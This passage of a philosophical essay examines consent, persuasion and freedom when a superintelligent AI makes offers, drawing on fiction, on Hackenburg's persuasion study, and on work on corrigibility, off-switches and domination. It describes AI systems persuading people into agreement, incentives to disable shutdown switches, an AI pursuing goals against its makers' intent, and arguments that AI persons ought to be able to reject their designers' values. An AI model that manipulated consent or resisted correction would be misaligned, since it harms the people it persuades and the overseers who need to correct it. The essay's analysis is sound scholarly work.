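In the game, Hazel at least understands what the robot proposes. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers a superintelligence with options that humans have no concepts for. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, and describes the results in short memoirs by the humans. The paper is about directing a superintelligent AI, but the memoirs raise a similar problem for consent.

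In one memoir, the humans may only give the ants information. They tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus strikes. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

In a later memoir, the humans may do whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences concludes that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. The narrator, a lowly ant spaceship engineer, hasn't had time to read all the competing theories.

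Suppose the humans needed an ant's consent before using the antifungal. They could ask her something she understood, such as whether she wanted more food, and treat her yes as consent to the antifungal. O'Neill's point rules this out, because the ant would have agreed to something else. They could guess what she would say if she understood microbiology, but an ant that understood microbiology would hardly be an ant, and her consent would be hypothetical. Or they could leave her untreated because she can't consent, and the fungus would kill her.

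Patients often consent to a procedure without understanding how it works. They agree to MRI scans, which depend on quantum physics, because they know what matters to them about the scan: it will be noisy, they will have to lie still, and it probably won't hurt. Hazel could agree in the same way to a cure that no human could understand, provided she understood what it would do to her. She couldn't do this if the effects were as hard to understand as the mechanism. If the superintelligence offered to turn her into several people who shared some of their memories, it could truthfully report that most of those who had tried it were pleased. But she might not know what "lonely" or "me" would mean in such a life, so she couldn't tell what the others were pleased about.

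Conitzer considers the possibility that humans, with enough effort and help, could follow anything important that a superintelligence understood. He doubts this, partly because quantum physics still seems to strain human comprehension a century after it was first developed. The example of the MRI patient suggests that this limit matters less for consent than for science. Conitzer also sets aside the possibility that AI might enhance human minds. A machine could offer to enlarge Hazel's mind so that she could understand its main offer, but she would have to use the mind she has now to decide whether to agree to the enlargement.

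### Agreeing in small steps

Trying something is often the best way to find out what it is like. According to Leveau-Vallier (2016), the woman in Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction" comes to accept headbands, nanobots (microscopic robots), rejuvenation and immortality step by step. Each worries her until she tries it, and then "it just didn't seem to matter". The publisher describes the stories in Stiegler's collection *The Gentle Seduction* (1990) as hopeful and technology as a "gentle seducer".

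Her worries may have gone because experience showed they were unfounded, or because each technology changed what she worried about, as the operations changed Owen over his hundred nights. She would say the same thing in either case, but she could learn more by taking off the headband for a month to see whether the worry came back.

Small steps also raise the chance of agreement. Suppose only 5% of people in her position would accept the final state if offered it at the start, but 95% of those who reached each of ten steps towards it would accept that step. About 60% would then accept all ten, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6. Some of the difference may come from what they learn on the way. But at no step does anyone ask them whether they want the final state, and someone who planned the sequence could take advantage of that. It would be fairer to tell people at the start where the steps were likely to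 lead and, before any step they couldn't undo, to ask them to judge the total change from where they began.

### Permission that never runs out

Permission to act on someone's behalf can outlast the person's ability to withdraw it. Scott Alexander (2012), in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, describes a magic earring that whispers advice to its wearer. It first says "Better for you if you take me off", and if the wearer ignores this, it never repeats the suggestion. Its later advice is always better than anything the wearer would have thought of. It advises first on major decisions, then on small ones such as breakfast, and eventually it directs single muscles with hisses and clicks that the wearer follows without thinking. Wearers usually become rich and much loved, with large, happy families, but priests preparing their bodies for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the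 brain most involved in reasoning, has wasted away.

An arrangement that lasts for years needs continuing consent. A new wearer's consent looks excellent because she is competent, nobody has threatened her, the earring itself has plainly warned her, and she can take it off whenever she likes. But eventually she may no longer be someone who could decide to take it off. If so, her failure to object in the twentieth year is no evidence that she still agrees.

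In the story's records, no wearer regretted following the earring's advice, and every wearer who disobeyed it regretted doing so. Taken literally, this means that every wearer regretted keeping it on, because its first whisper had advised each of them to take it off.

One reader asked why it mattered who was living such a successful life, as long as somebody was. Alexander asked in reply whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and lived a better version of her life. A later essay, *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"*, argues that the wearer may survive in the combination of earring and human. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the earring makes better decisions than the wearer would have made, and that achieving her goals better than she could doesn't make something her. If the essay is right, the woman who keeps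 the earring on in old age is still the one who can consent to it, but if the commenter is right, the earring is in effect giving itself permission to continue.

### A promise about one procedure

In the television series *Pluribus* (2025), an alien virus has turned almost everyone on Earth into a single contented mind, known as the Others. Thirteen people are immune. To absorb an immune person, the Others must make a special version of the virus from that person's stem cells, which they can't extract without consent. People who refuse seem to lose very little. Koumba Diabaté has politely declined and lives in a penthouse in Las Vegas, where the Others act out his fantasies with him. The novelist Carol Sturka phones them to say that she doesn't consent either.

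The Others nevertheless set out to make Carol happy. One of them, Zosia, spends days with her and becomes her lover. The Others also rebuild a diner that Carol knew early in her writing career and that had burned down years before, and they fill it with people who had moved away. Carol recognises that they are trying to distract her from undoing what the virus did, but she stays with Zosia for a while. According to TVLine's *Pluribus Star Rhea Seehorn And More Break Down Those Big Finale Twists*, Carol starts to become disillusioned when Zosia tells her that the Others love Manousos, another survivor, as much as they love her.

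In the last episode of the season, Carol learns that the Others no longer need her agreement. Years earlier she froze some of her eggs, hoping to have children with her wife, Helen, who has since died. They are now extracting stem cells from the eggs and expect her virus to be ready in about a month. Pajiba's *The Pluribus Finale and the Frustratingly Slow Genius of Vince Gilligan* calls their claim that they won't act against her will "carefully worded evasion".

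The Others need Carol's consent to take cells from her body. Carol cares about remaining a separate person, and the rule protects that only as long as the Others can't absorb her without taking those cells. When she agreed to freeze her eggs, she didn't agree to let the Others use them to absorb her, just as someone who lends a neighbour a ladder to clear his gutters hasn't agreed to let him climb through her bedroom window. The Others can't lie, and Zosia does tell Carol about the eggs, but by then telling her only serves as a warning.

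Another immune survivor, a teenage girl named Kusimayu, agrees to join the Others. She breathes in her virus while the people of her Peruvian village chant around her. As soon as she has joined, everyone falls silent, lets the animals go and walks away. She may have agreed because she wanted to share in the life of her village, but the Others knew that her joining would end it. If she didn't know to ask about that, honest answers to all her questions wouldn't have been enough to make her consent valid.

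### AI against expert persuaders

How easily a real AI system could obtain such a yes is partly an empirical question, and the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI systems out-argued champion debaters, offers some evidence. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. They compared each group of persuaders with a control condition in which an AI system chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. Persuasive conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes.

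| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

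The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded someone, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Any improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Across the first two experiments, the researchers estimated the persuasiveness of 275 people, and none of the estimates was above the AI average.

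The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers limited them to human length and speed. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and the number of accurate claims predicted it somewhat less well (R² = 0.75). This complicates the idea of securing informed consent by requiring a machine to tell people more. More information may leave Hazel better informed, but it may also persuade her to agree whether or not she should.

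We can't infer from the trial how likely Hazel would be to agree to uploading. A participant who moved 13 points on a policy gave up nothing, and no one in the donation experiment could lose more than £1. People deciding about their own brains would probably think for longer and talk to their families. But a superintelligence wouldn't have to stop after 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations build on one another. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so the AI might not be more persuasive than a doctor or sister Hazel already trusted.

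### Advisers, delays and trials

Hazel could have an adviser who gains nothing from either answer. The coaching results suggest that even a well-trained human shouldn't try to out-argue the machine. It might be better for the machine to submit its case in writing to the adviser, who would check it and explain it to her in his own words. Limiting the AI systems to human length and speed removed their lead over the coached debaters, so restricting how the machine communicates does seem to help. But the limited systems were still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and the machine might also persuade the adviser.

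A second superintelligence could check the first more thoroughly. If two checkers each missed one bad offer in ten, and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss one in a hundred. If they made the same mistakes, perhaps because one company trained both on the same data, they would still miss one in ten. Telling Hazel that she is talking to a machine would probably do little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

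There is better evidence for a waiting period, because most of the AI systems' effect on opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again months later. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The researchers didn't measure opinions in between, so their results can't show whether a week would have been long enough.

A delay would also help with Hazel's one bad evening in a hundred. If the machine needed a yes on three occasions a month apart, and each answer depended only on her mood that day, the chance of three yeses in a row would be one in a million. Someone with a settled wish to upload who said yes 95% of the time would pass about 86% of the time. The machine would have to leave her alone between the questions and stay away for a good while after any refusal. Otherwise it could spend the waiting period persuading her, or keep asking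 until she said yes three times in a row.

Waiting does not help someone whose alternatives are getting worse. Hazel's town is emptying as its residents upload, so in three months she would have even less reason to stay than she has now. A dying person cannot wait half a year to find out whether she still wants to be saved. Feinberg's sliding standard would still require great care over an irreversible choice, but here refusing is irreversible too.

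A reversible trial lets a person learn something before she commits. One of Alexander's readers proposed wearing the earring for only a day or two each week. If it told him to do something he couldn't see a plausible reason for, he would take it off for a month. The weekly limit is a good idea because he would regularly have to manage without the earring and could notice if this was getting harder. The other rule is weaker, since an adviser much cleverer than him could presumably find a plausible reason for almost anything.

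Permission could also expire unless the person renews it while free of the machine's influence. This would work for an earring or a daily adviser, but not for uploading that destroys the brain, because no one could go back afterwards and decide again. Hazel could first visit the simulated world through a screen, as the players in *Friendship Is Optimal* did, but she would learn only what it was like to visit. The machine would also have a strong incentive to make those visits unusually pleasant.

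### No stake in the answer

These safeguards would have less to prevent if the machine's score didn't depend on Hazel's answer. In the railway example, the system scored 9 if it changed what the retired man wanted and 2 if it had to rebuild the railway, so it gained 7 from his agreement. A designer could add 7 to its score whenever he refused. It would then score 9 either way, and a campaign that lowered its score by 2 would leave it with 7, so it wouldn't campaign.

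However, the system would have no reason to help him decide well either. If it could phrase its question in two ways and the misleading one was slightly shorter, it might choose that one to save effort. Nate Soares and colleagues had a related difficulty in *Corrigibility* (2015) when they tried to design a system that would let people switch it off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares's group found that such a system could at best be indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

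The robot in the off-switch game does have a stake in whether the plan is good for Hazel, because a bad plan would count against it too. Her honest answer is therefore useful to it, which gives it a reason to make sure she understands the question. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident that it knows best, so a designer might combine the two approaches. The machine would score the same whether she said yes or no, but it would lose points if an independent examiner found that she had misunderstood the offer.

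The examiner's test would be only as good as the examiner, and the machine might learn to coach people to pass it. Hazel also couldn't see how the machine's score worked, so someone she had reason to trust would have to inspect it and find out whether the company that owned the machine was paid for each upload.

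## Consent for whole populations and for those who cannot be asked

Suppose Hazel refuses to be uploaded, and the machine leaves her alone. Over the next two years, most of her town agrees to be uploaded, and the school and the doctor's surgery close. Each of her neighbours validly consented for himself, but Hazel, like the last man in *Friendship Is Optimal*, loses most of the life she wanted to go on living.

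A town can empty even if hardly anyone wants it to. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as his example. Suppose a town has 100 people, and each will leave once a certain number of others have gone. One person needs nobody to go first, the next needs one departure, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. Each departure triggers the next until everyone has gone. Now suppose a second town is the same, except that the person who needed one departure needs two. The first person leaves and the other 99 stay. In both towns, 99 people would have stayed if everybody else had. To empty the second town, a machine would have to persuade only one more person to leave.

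### Three neighbours and three vetoes

The residents could try to decide together. Suppose only three are left. Hazel wants to stay in the town. Idris will die within months unless he uploads. His sister June would be happy in the town or in the computer, but she can't bear for the three of them to be separated. The machine offers them three plans.

| Plan | Hazel | Idris | June |
|---|---|---|---|
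| Everyone uploads | Vetoes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Everyone stays | Accepts | Vetoes | Accepts |
| Each decides alone | Accepts | Accepts | Vetoes |

When a plan needs unanimous agreement, whoever sets the default has much of the power, because the default is what happens if no plan passes. In this case no plan passes. If the three carry on as they are, Idris dies, although he vetoed that plan as firmly as Hazel vetoed uploading. If the default had been that everyone uploads unless all three agree otherwise, Hazel's veto would have been worthless.

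Majority rule always gives an answer here, but the answer depends on June. Hazel and Idris both rank separate decisions second. If June slightly prefers the town, staying beats each of the other plans by two votes to one. If she slightly prefers the computer, uploading wins by the same margin. Her mild preference would determine whether Idris dies or the machine destroys Hazel's brain.

Most people would say that June has no right to decide either matter. A right of exit, under which each person decides alone, fits that judgement. It makes June's veto look weaker than Hazel's and Idris's, because they were protecting their own lives while she was trying to control where other people live. Her loss is still real. A designer could reduce it by requiring the machine to keep the surgery, the shops and the buses running for anyone who stays, though this wouldn't give June her brother back. The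 requirement would also raise the thresholds in Granovetter's town, because each departure would do less harm to those who remain.

Unanimous consent becomes very unlikely as a group grows. If each of 5,000 residents independently had a 99.9% chance of accepting a plan, the chance that all of them would accept is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that a group should choose its voting rule by weighing the harm that other people's decisions might do to a member against the effort of reaching agreement. By that reasoning, a majority could set the bus timetable but could not agree to the scanner on Hazel's behalf.

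### A default that nobody agreed to

Keeping things as they are leaves people in conditions they never agreed to, even though it can seem neutral because it requires no one to act. Idris never agreed to his illness, and no generation voted for the hospitals, borders and inheritances it was born into. Some philosophers have argued that people accept a country's rules by staying in it. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor labourer who knows no foreign language has no real choice about staying. He compared the labourer to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea, so his staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority. A right to leave is therefore of little use to people who have nowhere to go.

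In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, the test is to ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If they object to both, they need a reason for thinking that the present amount is about right. For example, people who don't want a machine to abolish pain rarely want it to increase pain either.

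There can be a reason to favor the existing arrangement. Hazel has a house, a trade and forty years of friendships that fit the town as it was, and any large change would waste them. The arrangement has some weight because people have built their lives on it, but very little of that weight comes from consent.

### A bargain with a stronger species

In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and take days to die. The Superhappies have abolished suffering among themselves and feel other beings' pain as their own, so they find human life distressing too. They are far more advanced than the humans and propose that all three species change.

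| Species | How it would change | What it would get in return |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eat their young only before they become conscious | The other two species take up the custom |
| Humans | Lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble; bear extra infants and eat most of them before they become conscious | The Superhappies make art that humans enjoy and acquire a sense of humour |
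| Superhappies | Learn to enjoy more complicated pleasures; eat infants on the same terms | The suffering they share comes to an end |

Fair terms don't make an agreement valid if one side can't refuse them. Akon, who commands the human ship, thinks the Superhappies are being fair and would have proposed the same terms if they had been the weaker side. He may be right, but the Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to refuse and intend to change them by force. They hope that humans will be "more reasonable", and one of Akon's officers points out that "no" doesn't seem to be one of the options.

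Akon says that he can decide but can't speak for all humankind. The Superhappies' negotiator replies that he isn't an unusual decision-maker, so his answer strongly indicates what others would say. But his yes alone is weak evidence. Someone who initially thought every rate of acceptance equally likely should expect about two-thirds of people to accept after hearing one yes. The Superhappies presumably know more about humans than that, but even if they could predict everyone's answer perfectly, they still wouldn't have everyone's permission.

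In one of Yudkowsky's two endings, humanity accepts the Superhappies' terms, and a quarter of the ship's crew kill themselves when they learn what the terms are. On Earth, many parents kill their children and then themselves before the alien ships arrive. The humans hide the deaths from the Superhappies, who would have tried to prevent them. Like Hume's passenger, who could leave the ship only by jumping into the sea, these people could escape the terms only by dying, and parents made that choice for their children.

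In the other ending, an adviser knocks Akon out and takes command, which his profession forbids. The crew blows up a star to cut off the route to Earth, and the roughly fifteen billion people living around it have less than four hours to escape. These people have no vote either, and the handful of officers have no more authority to refuse on humanity's behalf than Akon had to accept.

The negotiator's best argument concerns children. When Akon says that humans chose to keep pain, she answers that their children didn't. A child in pain only calls for it to stop, without contemplating its meaning. Adults who think suffering gives life depth are imposing that view on people too young to share it. But a child with toothache is asking for someone to treat the tooth, not to lose the ability to feel pain. One early reader suggested a better bargain, in which pain would be off from birth and anyone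 who wanted it could turn it on. This would protect children and leave adults a choice, though they would have to choose pain without ever having felt it.

Another reader asked what would happen if the Superhappies kept meeting new species. If each bargain gave equal weight to the values of three species, humanity's original values would have a weight of 1/3 after the first bargain and 1/81, or about 1%, after the fourth. The first three bargains would already have changed the values of the humans who approved the fourth.

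### The ninety per cent clause

In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", also from 2009, the machine doesn't negotiate. Its maker told it to make people happy and gave it 107 precautions, including bans on lying and on tampering with minds. It concludes that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible without such tampering, so it sends all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and creates new companions for both.

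Stephen Grass wakes up in a cell beside a beautiful woman who is five minutes old, and learns that he won't see his wife, Helen, for decades. When he objects, the AI tells him that it can predict every argument he will make. It also knows exactly how people would have wanted it programmed if they had foreseen the consequences, but nothing in its program makes it care.

One of the 107 precautions works like a vote, in which the AI dies if 90% of the human species asks it to. The figure is 89.8% when Stephen makes his request, and moments later the AI is gone. But the men stay on Mars, because everything the AI did to make them happy remains in place. The precaution lets people remove the AI but not reverse what it has done, and they can use it only after the AI has acted.

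The threshold is also very demanding, because just over a tenth of humanity could keep the AI running by saying nothing. Children under five make up about 8% of the world's population. If they count towards the total but can't ask the AI to stop, about 98% of everyone else would have to ask. A clause that protected people adequately would require far fewer requests to halt the plan before it began.

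Some readers thought the world on Mars sounded rather good, and Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. If those readers meant it, the AI could have asked for volunteers instead of moving people there without their consent.

### A society people can leave

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, vastly intelligent machines called Minds run the Culture's ships and artificial worlds, and its human citizens live for centuries without needing to work. Banks explained in his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) that anyone may call a vote on anything, and every human or machine the result affects may take part. People who dislike the outcome can leave, and a large part of the Culture seceded when it voted for war with a neighbouring empire. In *The State of the Art*, a man named Linter decides to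 stay on Earth in the 1970s and persuades his ship to remove most of the improvements to his body, and muggers later kill him in New York.

Being able to leave is worth more in the Culture than in Hazel's town or on Akon's Earth. A person who leaves has somewhere to live and a ship to take him there, and the society he rejects doesn't collapse when he goes. The Minds gain little by keeping him, so they have little reason to make the alternatives worse.

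Banks recognised that this didn't settle everything. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone tempts a champion player to cheat, then blackmails him into a mission that the Minds want him to accept. His consent would not pass any test in the last section. The Culture also interferes in civilisations whose people never joined it. In *Look to Windward* (2000), one such attempt, though well meant, sets off a civil war that kills billions of people who had no vote in the Culture and nowhere else to go.

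### What people would have agreed to

Infants, people in comas and people who don't exist yet can't be asked for their consent. Surgeons who operate on an unconscious crash victim usually assume that she would agree if she could. John Rawls applied a similar idea to a whole society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would choose to live under if they didn't know whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not.

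The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A buyer can't demand it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that the owner would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin accepted that imagining an agreement might help to show that an arrangement is fair, but then the fairness justifies the arrangement and the imagined agreement adds nothing. The Superhappies could truthfully say that humans who had never known pain would have accepted their bargain, but this would give them no more right to impose it than the buyer has to the painting.

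David Enoch defended a limited role for hypothetical consent in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He distinguished two things people may want from autonomy: sovereignty, or having the final say, and non-alienation, or having a life that fits one's deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can help a person's life fit those commitments, but it can't give her the final say.

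If a woman whose religion forbids blood transfusions is unconscious, her doctor decides without her whether he gives her blood or withholds it. But if she is devout, giving her blood leaves her with a life at odds with her faith, and what she would have said is a good reason to withhold it. If she is awake, the doctor should ask her. Enoch's distinction therefore gives little support to a machine that predicts Hazel's answer to avoid asking her, or to Coherent Extrapolated Volition when it overrules people who can speak for themselves. It gives no guidance for a newborn, who has no deep commitments yet, so a machine would have to go by the child's interests, including keeping open the choices she will later want to make.

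### Norms instead of one plan for everybody

The three neighbours deadlocked because one machine was offering a single plan for everybody. The role-based standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose would avoid this, because each of many AI systems would have its own norms, negotiated among the people it affects. People who could never agree on how to live may well agree on how a hospital's triage system should treat them. For example, a Catholic and an atheist can both want it to prioritise the sickest patient.

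They contrast this with adding up everyone's preferences, which rewards people for exaggerating. Suppose a machine runs a late bus if the residents' scores add up to more than zero. Two residents value the bus at +3 each, and a third, who dislikes the noise, values it at −4. If all three answer honestly, the total is +2 and the bus runs. If the third resident claims −10, the total is −4 and it doesn't. Adding up preferences also mixes questions that people would rather keep separate. A woman may prefer, all things considered, that her son gets the last hospital bed, and still judge that a fair hospital wouldn't give it to him for her sake. A system that collected only her preference would not record that judgement.

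If a negotiation requires every stakeholder to agree, any one of them can hold out for better terms, and a person with a strong alternative can hold out longer than a person without one. Someone must also speak for infants and people not yet born. The proposal suits many limited systems better than one superintelligence, because a system that can rebuild the whole town has no single role for a norm to cover. That may be a reason to prefer many limited systems, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the aim of aligning one powerful AI with humanity as a whole.

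### A kind master

People might agree on excellent norms and still depend on a superintelligence's willingness to follow them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind.

He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom freedom requires more than an absence of interference. One party dominates another, Pettit argues, to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they see them. A tenant whose landlord can evict her at a day's notice may laugh at his jokes and not mention the damp, even if he never evicts her. She fails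 Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would be incompatible with people's freedom even if it carried out only what they had decided, because power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and they must be able to stop it if it fails to, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. The 90% clause in "Failed Utopia #4-2" briefly makes the AI hostage to people's opinion, but only when it is too late for them to prevent anything.

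Sparrow thinks a superintelligence would make people unfree even if its designers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. He admits that this case pushes intuitions about freedom to their limits. In his view, people would be free only if the AI were unable to want to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixed motives would also be dangerous if the AI's idea of people's interests came to differ from their own.

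This standard may be too strict. Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that any large enough group of citizens could dominate the rest if it chose to act together, so on Pettit's definition no one is ever free. Hazel's neighbours could have burned her house down at any time. If she was free among them because they were very unlikely to do it, a sufficiently reliable machine might leave her free too. A defender of Sparrow could answer that her neighbours would have had to organise, and that some would have warned her or taken her side. A single superintelligence has no peers to restrain it. Several superintelligences that could restrain one another would be closer to Hazel's old situation, but her safety would then depend on a balance of power in which she played no part.

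In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad. Many religious people believe they already live under a being with unlimited power over them, and few regard this as a misfortune. But they usually also believe this being is perfectly good, and nobody could know that about a machine a company had built in a hurry.

Freedom from domination also isn't the only thing people value. Idris would probably accept a master in exchange for his life, and employers, husbands or governments already dominate some people badly. Sparrow is right that people lose freedom even under a kind superintelligence. But his conclusion that they have strong reason to halt research that might lead to one also depends on how that loss compares with what it could give them.

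### People made to want their role

Sparrow thinks people could be free alongside a superintelligence only if it could not want to harm them. If the AI is a person, building it that way may wrong it. The ponies that CelestAI creates as companions raise the same problem, because they have minds of their own and CelestAI made them to suit someone else.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that nobody should make such AI persons. By a person he means anything with moral standing like a human's, for example because it can suffer, rejoice and reason as people do. His main example is Klara, the robot narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), who devotes herself to a sick girl and would gladly die to improve the girl's life a little. She ends up in a junkyard, perfectly content. Schwitzgebel calls her creation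 an atrocity because her makers gave her the intelligence to see herself as anyone's equal but not the feelings that would let her act on that understanding.

In Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a talking cow recommends cuts of its own body to diners and goes off cheerfully to shoot itself. Everyone gets what they want, so if the scene still seems wrong, something besides satisfying preferences must matter.

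Schwitzgebel's explanation is that the cow lacks self-respect, which he thinks is valuable in itself. Most people agree that a person should recognise the worth of others, and he argues that it would be odd if the only person whose worth she could ignore were herself. If she saw a train full of passengers in a mirror, thought they all deserved respect, and then noticed that one of them was her, she would have no reason to exclude that passenger.

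The argument has two premises. A safe and aligned AI, one that never acts against human interests and whose goals match human goals, can't reject its designers' values or rebel against oppression. Any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both. It follows that no AI with that standing should be safe and aligned. A company that wants a safe machine should therefore build one that isn't a person, and if it can't tell whether a design would be a person, it shouldn't make that design safe and aligned.

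Petersen has defended making AI servants by comparing them with people who are happy to wash dishes for a living. Schwitzgebel knows such a man, Cam, who has cleared up in a university cafeteria for decades and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. But Cam would quit if the job became unbearable, and he wouldn't give up his motorcycle just because someone else wanted it. Similarly, a soldier may admirably throw himself on a grenade to save a child's life, but it would be a mistake to do so to save only the child's left hand. By Schwitzgebel's definitions, a robot with Cam's self-respect would be neither safe nor aligned, though it would be a good colleague.

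Klara never agreed to any of this, but no one consents to being created. Hazel's parents couldn't have asked her, because she didn't exist yet. If the lack of consent made it wrong to create Klara, it would also make it wrong to have children. It also doesn't help to say that Klara would have consented, because her makers designed her to approve. Her approval is no better as evidence than Owen's gladness after his operation.

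Schwitzgebel's objection doesn't depend on consent, so this reply doesn't answer it. He considers the related argument that Klara would rather exist as a servant than not exist at all. Suppose two parents have a child, planning to give him a happy life and then painlessly kill him at nine to save money. The child might be glad to have lived, but his parents would still have done something terrible. The comparison is a little unfair to Klara's makers, who didn't plan to kill her, and Schwitzgebel allows that making happy slaves may be less wrong than this. He would also make an exception to his rule if a single safe and aligned AI were the only way to save humanity. He doesn't expect to persuade classical utilitarians, who would see a world of delighted servants as full of pleasure.

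Parents also shape their children's wants, sometimes deliberately. A farmer may raise his daughter to love the farm because he needs somebody to take it over, but he can't guarantee that she will, and she may move to the city and become a dentist. A maker who can choose every want removes that possibility, which seems to be what is wrong with Klara's design and perhaps with the ponies'. The woman in Stephen's cell is in a better position because she can at least disagree with her maker. The AI made her to suit a man, yet she tells Stephen that she would never have done this to anyone. If she decided that she didn't like him, she would be free to leave, though everyone else on Mars would be either a man or a woman made for a man.

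## Whether satisfied values are enough for a good life

Hazel's neighbour Idris, who would have died within months, decides to upload. Suppose his consent is valid by every test, nobody has tampered with his wants, and he spends the next two hundred years in a simulated town where he gets nearly everything he cares about. Some philosophers would say his life could still lack something good.

### Nozick's machine

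The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined scientists who could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while her body floated in a tank. She would choose her experiences from a large library and, once in the tank, think they were really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, and he took this to show that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

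Robert Nozick suggested several reasons for refusing to enter the experience machine, a tank that would give people whatever experiences they wanted. People want to do things, such as write a novel, and not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had been in the tank for years was brave or kind. The tank would also limit them to a world that people had made.

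Nozick then imagined better machines. One could turn the user into whatever sort of person she wanted to be. Another, the "result machine", could produce in the world any result she would have produced herself. He still found these machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them. A superintelligence that satisfies wants is a kind of result machine. If it rebuilt the retired man's railway overnight, he would have his trains, but he might also have wanted to bring them back himself.

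In a 1989 version, Nozick put everyone in the same tank and gave them one shared illusion. He thought this was less objectionable than a solitary illusion, but still objectionable. Idris is neither deceived nor alone if he knows that his town is simulated, lives among real people and makes his own choices. Someone can therefore refuse Nozick's tank without having to think that Idris has lost something.

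### Real friends and convincing puppets

Idris plays guitar in a band with four friends. In one version of his town, the friends have minds of their own. In another, they are puppets, software that laughs at the right moments and feels nothing. His evenings feel exactly the same to him in both versions.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. On this theory, Idris is equally well off in both towns, though the town with real friends may be a better place because four more people enjoy the evening.

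On a desire theory, the puppets leave him worse off if he wants friends who like him, even if he never finds out. Philosophers have usually thought that this protects desire theories from Nozick's objection, but Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions this. Some people would like to plug in, however, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that, on a standard desire theory, their lives would go better in the tank, which most people find hard to accept.

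According to objective-list theories, some things are good for a person whether or not he wants them. The usual lists include friendship, knowledge and achievement. Nozick similarly thought contact with reality was important "whether or not we desire it". On such a theory, learning a difficult guitar solo in a simulated town is a real achievement for Idris. He can also have real friendships there, but not with puppets, even if he wouldn't mind.

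| Theory | Real friends | Puppets, and he wants real friends | Puppets, and he doesn't mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Good | Equally good | Equally good |
| Satisfied desire | Good | Worse | Equally good |
| Objective goods | Good | Worse | Worse |

The last two columns matter for a machine that can change what people want. If it measured Idris's life by satisfied desires, it could replace his friends with puppets and then make him stop minding. Measured by an objective list, the second step would not improve his life. Such a list would also count what people with adaptive preferences have lost, but someone has to decide what goes on it.

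### Asking people whether they would plug in

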